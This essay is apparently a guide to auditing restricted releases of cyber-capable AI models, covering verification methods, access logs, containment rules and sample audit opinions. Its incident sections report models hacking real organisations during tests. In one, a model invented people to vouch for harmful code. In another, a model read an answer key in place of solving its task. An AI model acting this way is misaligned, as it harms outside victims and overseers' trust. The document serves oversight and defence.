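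The host could prepare detectors that match the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors bring in a warhead they already trust, perhaps one taken at random from a deployed missile, and decide by chance which set of detectors goes with which object. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten rounds undetected.

An auditor who lets the developer supply the model for testing may receive a special copy. It is safer for the auditor to pick one of the computers that serve the developer's partners, at random and at short notice, and test the model running there.

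### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that the developer and the auditor have carried out each method properly.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Cost | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file has not changed since someone else recorded the hash | Nothing, until the developer opens it | Almost none | The hash function and whoever recorded the date |
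| Zero-knowledge proof of an exploit | Some input brings this program to the forbidden state | Usually the program, the type of harm and the length of the run | Minutes to days of computing, plus expert work; impractical for browsers and kernels | The statement, the compiler and the proof system |
| Rerun in a laboratory | The exploit works on the real software, and how often | The result to the public; possibly the exploit to the staff | Perhaps a day of skilled work | The laboratory and its staff |
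| Exploit test with attestation | The agreed program ran the exploit and got this result | The result and the test program | Special hardware and a carefully written test program | The manufacturer, the test program and whoever has physical access |
| Model test with attestation | A model with this hash produced this result under recorded conditions | The hashes, the settings and the result | The same, on machines large enough for the model | The same, and that partners use the model with this hash |
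| Zero-knowledge proof about a model | A committed model gave this answer | The commitment and the answer | Too high for long searches with large models | The statement and the proof system |

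## Checking who has access and keeping the audit contained

If a withheld model is as dangerous as its developer claims, the restriction protects people only while the developer keeps unauthorised users out. An auditor has to check this from account records, contracts and logs, because laboratory tests can't establish who has access. The audit also adds risk by giving another organisation access to the model and the audit's findings.

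### What to inspect

A list of approved companies doesn't show which people can use the model. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the first Glasswing partners probably had access to Mythos Preview (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The auditor therefore needs the names of everyone with access and a record of who sent requests to the model.

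| What to inspect | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | The people at each partner who can use the model | A partner that doesn't know how many of its staff have access |
| Vetting | The written criteria, who applied them, and the rejected applications | Exceptions without a recorded reason |
| Contractor accounts | Every outside firm that can reach the developer's systems, and which models each account can open | Accounts that can open any model |
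| Access logs | All requests to the model, including those through cloud companies and contractors | A request that matches no approved user |
| Protection of the weights | Who can read the file, and how much data has left the computers that hold it | One person who can copy the file alone |
| Response to misuse | For each case, the dates of the first misuse, the alert and the end of access | Cases that outsiders noticed first |

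The weights need the strictest protection. A developer can close an account within minutes, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, and a thief could run that copy without any monitoring.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the members used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group guessed the model's location from what it had learned about Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly but not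 for cybersecurity.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's cybersecurity centre issued on 28 April, put the number of people at three. It also relayed Anthropic's statement that the company had revoked their access and knew of no other problems with access. The details of how the group got in still come from Bloomberg's reporting.

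A review of the partner list would not have caught the group, because it reportedly got access through a contractor. Monitoring for cyberattacks would probably have missed it too, if the group really avoided that kind of work. The check most likely to have worked is a daily comparison of every request with the list of approved users, covering contractors' systems as well as Anthropic's own. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, so a series of requests about anything else should also have stood out.

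Another check might have prevented the access altogether. If the group got in by working out where the model was, the system lacked the same kind of check as the library's website. An auditor can test for this by using an ordinary contractor account to request the restricted model at its correct address. The system should refuse the request.

The group had access for at least two weeks. Anthropic's first public statement mentioned a report of the access, so an auditor should ask whether the company had noticed anything before journalists did.

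The online group that got in reportedly had a contractor among its members and leaked information to work from, so its success doesn't support Lindner's conclusion that China must already have got in if a random group could. Anthropic said it knew of no other problems, but if the contractor's systems kept poor records, the company could have missed a more careful intruder.

The incident also affected policy. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says that unauthorised access to restricted models was reportedly one of two reasons for the government's order in June to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so the order shut out everyone. An auditor should therefore check whether the account records contain the facts a restriction depends on, or might soon depend on, such as each user's employer and country.

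### Who got early access

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners because many other organisations rely on their software. Besides the large technology companies, Fortune (2026) names the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Tech Brew mentions the Pentagon. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and in October became one tier of a programme that security professionals can apply to.

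Small open-source maintainers mostly received the model's findings but not access to the model itself. Anthropic scanned their projects, sent them reports, and partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help them process the reports. These maintainers can fix what Anthropic finds, but they can't use the model to check their next version before releasing it.

The June expansion partly filled the gap in medical and industrial systems that Schneier and Lie had criticised. But hospitals usually can't repair the software in their scanners, so the auditor should check whether the companies that make such equipment also have access.

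Organisations in other countries also had to wait. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own models to organisations left out of Glasswing, such as European banks. If those models were nearly as good, being left out disadvantaged the banks less, but the comparison claim was also weaker.

### Measuring whether early access led to earlier patches

The published evidence mostly compares partners with their own earlier performance. In May, Anthropic wrote that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. But organisations without Mythos Preview were patching more as well. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.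 Anthropic didn't say how severe those were, so nobody can use these figures to work out how much of the partners' improvement came from Mythos Preview.

An auditor can get a better estimate by comparing the first partners with the organisations that joined in June. Suppose the first partners each patched 20 serious flaws a month before April and 100 a month in April and May. The later organisations also started at 20 each but rose to 45 a month in April and May, using public models. The first partners each patched 80 more flaws a month than before and the later organisations 25 more, so the estimated benefit of early access is 55 flaws a month per partner.

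This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally. The first partners probably had larger security teams, so the auditor should compare organisations of similar size. A lottery would be a fairer method. When more suitable organisations apply than the developer can admit, it could admit some at random and compare their patches with those of the rest a few months later.

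The auditor can keep the code from before each patch and run every new public model on it to estimate how much earlier the patch came, which a count of patches doesn't show. If a partner patched a flaw on 1 May and public models first find it on 1 August, early access may have given defenders a lead of three months. If a public model could already find the flaw in April, the partner didn't need the withheld model to find it. Any delay before users install the patch shortens the lead.

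The auditor should collect the same figures from organisations that the developer turned away, and ask whether attackers exploited any flaws in their systems that the model could have found. Homeland Security Newswire argues for giving such tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users get them too. Figures from both groups would help readers judge that trade-off, but wouldn't be enough to resolve it.

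Partners' confidentiality agreements could also reduce the benefit by keeping a flaw or defensive technique that one partner discovered from others who needed to know about it. Anthropic later relaxed the terms, but partners may still not have shared what they found. The auditor should count the warnings that partners sent to outsiders before and after the change, and obtain a written waiver so that partners can disclose this information.

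### Handling rules for the auditor

A random sample of 300 findings could leave an auditor holding 200 or more real, unpatched flaws in software from many different organisations. That makes the auditor an attractive target for thieves, and probably an easier one than the developer. The audit agreement should include a handling procedure along these lines:

1. Separate the roles. The person who draws the sample sees only identifiers, each reviewer sees only the findings assigned to them, and the author of the report sees only verdicts and totals.
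2. Make as few copies as possible. Reviewers read the findings on the developer's premises where they can, and the auditor logs every copy with a name and a date.
3. Use isolated machines. The computers that hold the findings have no network connection, and nobody uses them for other work.
4. Set a deletion date for every file. Reviewers erase an exploit once they have recorded their verdict, and the auditor keeps only its hash.
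5. Accept a duty to disclose. If the tests uncover a new flaw, the auditor reports it to the maintainer, and the disclosure window starts that day. The developer can't veto or delay the report.
6. Close the auditor's accounts when the work ends, and have the developer confirm it.

If someone steals the findings, the auditor should tell every affected maintainer immediately, even though this may embarrass the auditor and the developer. A maintainer who knows of the theft can work faster on the patch.

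Logs of what the model did during the tests need to be kept much longer than exploits. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. If the company had deleted its test logs after six months, it might never have found out.

### Tests that reached live systems

That break-in was one of several incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real organisations during testing. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, as a withheld model would be in an audit.

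Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six runs, in three separate incidents, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. The exercises involved Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, and the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic had stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

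In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

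Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day its internal review began and promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on vendors. But the review missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them, and with them the January incident, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* adds that the model in the January test had accidentally made its task impossible. It tried eight times to quit, but couldn't, and then looked for other ways to finish.

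Other developers had similar incidents during testing with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the fictional company's name. Meta then confirmed, in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that one of its models had gained internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular and exploited a flaw in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems.

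Google's case dated from May but became public only in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies and stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Google told the companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, notified the authorities. It saw no need for a public announcement. Its reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that its safety checks had worked as intended. That reason is weak, because the model stopped only after getting in, and other testers could have learned from the case.

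Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise. Irregular's staff had checked the exercise's fictional name but missed a little-known website that used it, which explains why several developers had almost the same accident. But the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from three different exercises, and correcting that name would have prevented only the first. Their common cause was the open internet connection. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

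The British AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the strongest candidates to lead an audit, had an incident of a different kind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, two of the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

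The nine runs don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because they were not independent. One run left public messages and accounts that later runs found and used.

The institute's staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, but had never told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, and the staff ended every run within an hour. The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen.

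An open internet connection can also spoil the result. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of the model Kimi in which another firm, Frontier Security, blocked most of the internet but left one site open for software updates. Kimi found the test's answer key on that site and read it instead of solving the task.

### Containment requirements

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded to these incidents by calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. An auditor can already write such requirements into the audit agreement:

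1. Keep the network closed by default, and confirm this before each batch of tests by trying to connect to the outside from the test machine. Anthropic relied on a shared understanding that turned out to be wrong.
2. Install the necessary tools beforehand. If a test still needs the internet, approve each site separately and check that it doesn't contain the answers.
3. Have the developer and the tester sign one description of the set-up, including what the model can reach and who is watching.
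4. Compare fictional names and addresses with real ones before every run, because somebody may have registered a matching name since the last one.
5. Tell the model truthfully what it can reach and what is off limits. Check that the task can be solved, and give the model a way to quit.
6. Stop a run automatically if it contacts an unapproved address.
7. Start each run from a clean copy, with no accounts or files from earlier runs.
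8. Decide in advance who can halt the tests, who will tell any victims and how soon, and when the incident will become public.

According to Irregular, logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack, so software that searches them for suspicious behaviour flags almost everything. The sixth requirement avoids this problem because any connection to an outside address during a closed test is an error, whatever the model is doing.

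An auditor who checks only a sample of the logs afterwards will probably miss rare incidents. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If an auditor had picked 300 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, they would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six with incidents.

Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested on a closed network may seem less dangerous than it is. This matters little for most of an audit, because a model can reproduce known flaws, write exploits and search source code on an isolated computer. For simulated attacks on whole networks, the auditor can report the success rate as a minimum.

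## Stating the audit's conclusion and deciding when the restriction should end

An auditor finishes her tests knowing much that she can't publish, so readers have to take part of her conclusion on trust. She should therefore tell them how much she saw, who could change her text and how long the conclusion will hold.

### What an opinion contains

For each of the five claims, the auditor gives one of three conclusions:

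- **Supported:** the results met the threshold that the developer wrote down before the tests.
- **Not supported:** the auditor tested the claim and the results fell short. The claim may still be true.
- **Could not be tested:** the auditor lacked the evidence, and she names whoever withheld it.

An auditor under pressure may prefer to write "could not be tested" about a claim that failed, because it sounds less hostile. Readers may then ask for more evidence, when the failed test is a reason to doubt the developer's case.

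The auditor also states which version of the model she tested and when, what access she had, and what the developer refused. A company can call an embarrassing passage dangerous to get it redacted, so she should mark each redaction with its length and the reason for it. Someone who works for neither the auditor nor the developer should read the redacted passages and state publicly whether any of them would change a conclusion.

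The auditor also needs to set a deadline for publishing each missing passage. When she publishes the opinion, she can include a separate hash commitment for each passage. A single hash of the whole report would be less useful, because nobody could check it until the last passage was public.

### A sample opinion

The developer Larch and its model Heron are invented, as are all the figures.

> **Opinion on the restricted release of Heron, 1 March 2027**
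>
> Larch gives Heron to only 30 companies. The evidence supports keeping it from the public for now, because it writes far more exploits than public models do and Larch's blocks don't stop enough of them. Between 11 January and 19 February, the auditor tested the version those companies use. With its safeguards off, Heron wrote working exploits for 31 of 60 known flaws in server software, above Larch's threshold of 20. The best public model wrote 9 at the same cost, so Heron also met Larch's threshold of three times as many, though it would have missed a threshold of five times. Larch's claim about finding flaws is not supported, because Heron found 22 of 40 and the public model 19, and Larch's threshold was twice as many. Testers got 12 of the 31 exploits past Larch's best blocks, above Larch's limit of 3. Larch's records matched its list of users, but the auditor could not test containment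 because one of two cloud companies refused to provide its logs. The evidence does not support Larch's statement that partners gain an important head start. Larch expected most of the flaws its partners patched to be beyond public models, but a public model found 33 of the 40 that the auditor sampled. Larch also refused to provide its own failed tests, so every success rate here comes from the auditor's runs. The auditor accepted 11 of the 14 redactions Larch asked for, and an engineer chosen by both sides read all 11 and found none that would change a conclusion. The auditor will restore each passage within 30 days of the relevant patch, and all of them by 1 September. This opinion lapses on 1 June 2027, or earlier if a public model writes 11 of the 60 exploits.

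The number 11 follows from Larch's threshold, because Heron's 31 exploits are more than three times 10 but less than three times 11. The public model has 9, so two more exploits would overturn one of the conclusions on which the restriction rests. Chance alone could raise its count from 9 to 11 in a second round of tests, so reaching 11 should lead to a larger test and should not end the restriction by itself.

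### Outside reviews to learn from

In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR marks where it relied on secret evidence. The review is a good model for auditors of restricted releases, but they would still need a separate conclusion for each claim, because a developer can be right about its model and wrong about its safeguards.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published reports on the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 that show how to treat a hurried investigation. METR was short of time and relied on AI agents, which affects some findings more than others. Anyone with access to the logs can check an agent's message about the attack, but a claim that no agent did a certain thing depends on how thoroughly someone searched.

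An auditor also has to keep the developer's statements separate from her own. OpenAI, for example, believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes the company as basing this belief on "retrospective testing". The belief may be correct, but an auditor who had not repeated the tests could report it only as OpenAI's.

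The British AI Security Institute reported a partly flawed test well. For its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network without planting any route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started both models further inside the network than the institute intended. The institute disclosed the error and explained the unfinished run. It also said that it had switched the safeguards off, and that a real attacker would first have to get in and then avoid detection. From these disclosures, readers can tell that the result is evidence about capability but not about the safeguards.

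### Why an opinion expires

After the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. One example concerns Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, "because the baseline moved" and every scanner now detects the flaw.

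The comparison claim can also become outdated without any change to the withheld model. Shao counts four cyber models from OpenAI alone in 2026, released in April, June, August and November. At that pace, a conclusion about what public models can't do will probably be out of date within three months. Some events should trigger a new check sooner.

| Event | Claim to check again | What the auditor repeats |
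|---|---|---|
| A public model comes close to the withheld model's scores | Comparison | The same tasks, with the new public model |
| Safeguards become stronger or weaker | Safeguards | The runs with safeguards on, including legitimate work |
| The developer admits more users | Containment and benefit | The access review, and interviews with organisations still left out |
| Users install the patches for flaws the model found | Benefit | The search for flaws, on the patched software |
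| An outsider gets in or steals the weights | Containment | The review of logs, and an estimate of whom the restriction still keeps out |
| The developer replaces the withheld model | All five | A shorter version of the whole audit |

The restriction shouldn't end automatically when the opinion lapses, because a lapse doesn't mean that the model has become safe. But the developer should stop citing the opinion and either commission a new check or admit that nobody has recently examined the reasons for the restriction. The best time to set the conditions for ending a restriction is at its start, when the developer doesn't yet know which result will suit it. Larch could promise to release Heron generally if public models pass the agreed score in the larger test, or if Larch's blocks let through no more than 3 of the 31 exploits without stopping too much honest work.

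### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government imposed its restriction on 12 June without publishing a case that anyone could audit. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by then. The unauthorised access to restricted models was one reported reason for the restriction. Homeland Security Newswire gives another, that users could sometimes get past the safeguards of public models.

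The second reason came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

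Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He works for an AI security company, so he isn't disinterested, but he was a second reader from outside Anthropic. He also said almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the order, a claim that is harder to check than his view of the analysis.

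Both replies address the jailbreak, but neither answers the worry about unauthorised access, which fits the order better. The order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards can't explain why the government restricted Mythos 5. The order also singled out foreign nationals, although a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. An auditor would have asked the government which claim it disputed. If it disputed the claim about containment, the access logs mattered far more than the comparison with GPT-5.5.

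AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

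If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the new classifier doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. The public explanation from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, doesn't make the reason clear either. He wrote of two weeks' work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, joint research and faster warnings about jailbreaks, and those promises may have influenced the decision as much as any test result.

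With Amazon's prompts and the code, an outsider could have checked the comparison in an afternoon, because the other models were public. Anthropic's post names the models but not the vulnerabilities, and doesn't give the number of attempts the 99% is based on. Blocking one technique is also weak evidence that a rephrased version would be blocked. On the published evidence, an auditor could call Anthropic's comparison plausible but could not test the government's containment concern.

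Anthropic's draft scale would settle such disputes by first scoring what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. If it adds nothing, the score is zero and the assessment stops. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably score zero. The test is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it just after losing 18 days of sales to a finding of this kind, so someone else should choose the thresholds.

### Three releases by OpenAI

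OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name them. It said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also mentioned unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. In effect, OpenAI was saying that nobody knew enough yet, which can justify a short delay but gives an auditor nothing to test.

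OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release thirteen days later, rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", and described safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient. Outsiders could try those safeguards from that day on, but they would have needed the government's results to learn whether its review had found anything. By August, vetted defenders could use Sol without its system-level cyber blocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This made Sol's underlying ability easier to check, but it also widened access enough to justify reassessing containment.

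OpenAI made a testable capability claim about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines "Critical" as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For example, OpenAI said Astra had combined two zero-days, which the company was reporting to the maintainers. An auditor could have confirmed this with the maintainers before the public could. The institute's external test in December later supported the claim.

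OpenAI released Astra two days later with its most advanced cyber features blocked. The evidence for doing so concerned the safeguards and came mainly from OpenAI itself. In August the company had promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. An auditor should ask which of them tested the blocks as well as the model, and what each concluded. Sam Altman also defended the release by saying that it was not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). That is an opinion about who should have access, so it doesn't help an auditor judge whether the blocks work.

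OpenAI kept a dated log of its corrections to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after the release, it added a warning that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. An audit opinion should have a similar log, so that a reader who relied on the first version can see what changed.

GPT-6 Cyber came with the most figures. OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws and to write exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification was limited. Even so, an outsider could have followed up several of the claims:

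- Mozilla rated all 81 Firefox flaws high in severity and has released fixes for many of them, so it can confirm the findings. It was also an early user of the model.
- OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to maintainers. An auditor could draw a random sample and ask the recipients.
- Dragos, an industrial security company, said that a model had found two zero-days in power-plant software in its laboratory. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Dragos as saying only "a frontier model". The auditor would have to ask which version it was.

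The comparison claim is weaker, because the reported comparisons are with OpenAI's own models. In one test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while the version of Astra for vetted defenders refused them all. This shows that the two models differ in what they refuse, but not what Astra could do with its refusals removed.

OpenAI gave a schedule for widening access. It also reported that GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of test runs, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. This is useful evidence that the model stays within limits, but it doesn't show that customers will comply with them.

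An audit opinion issued with GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November would have needed a new check within two weeks. On 17 November OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's description of the two new models as the most capable the company had released for cybersecurity tasks. If that comparison includes GPT-6 Cyber, a public model had overtaken a restricted one in 12 days. The public version has blocks, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) describes as stricter than before. But according to the system card, OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks decline and adjusted the models' refusals in response. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra's blocks in place and skilled testers trying to get past them.
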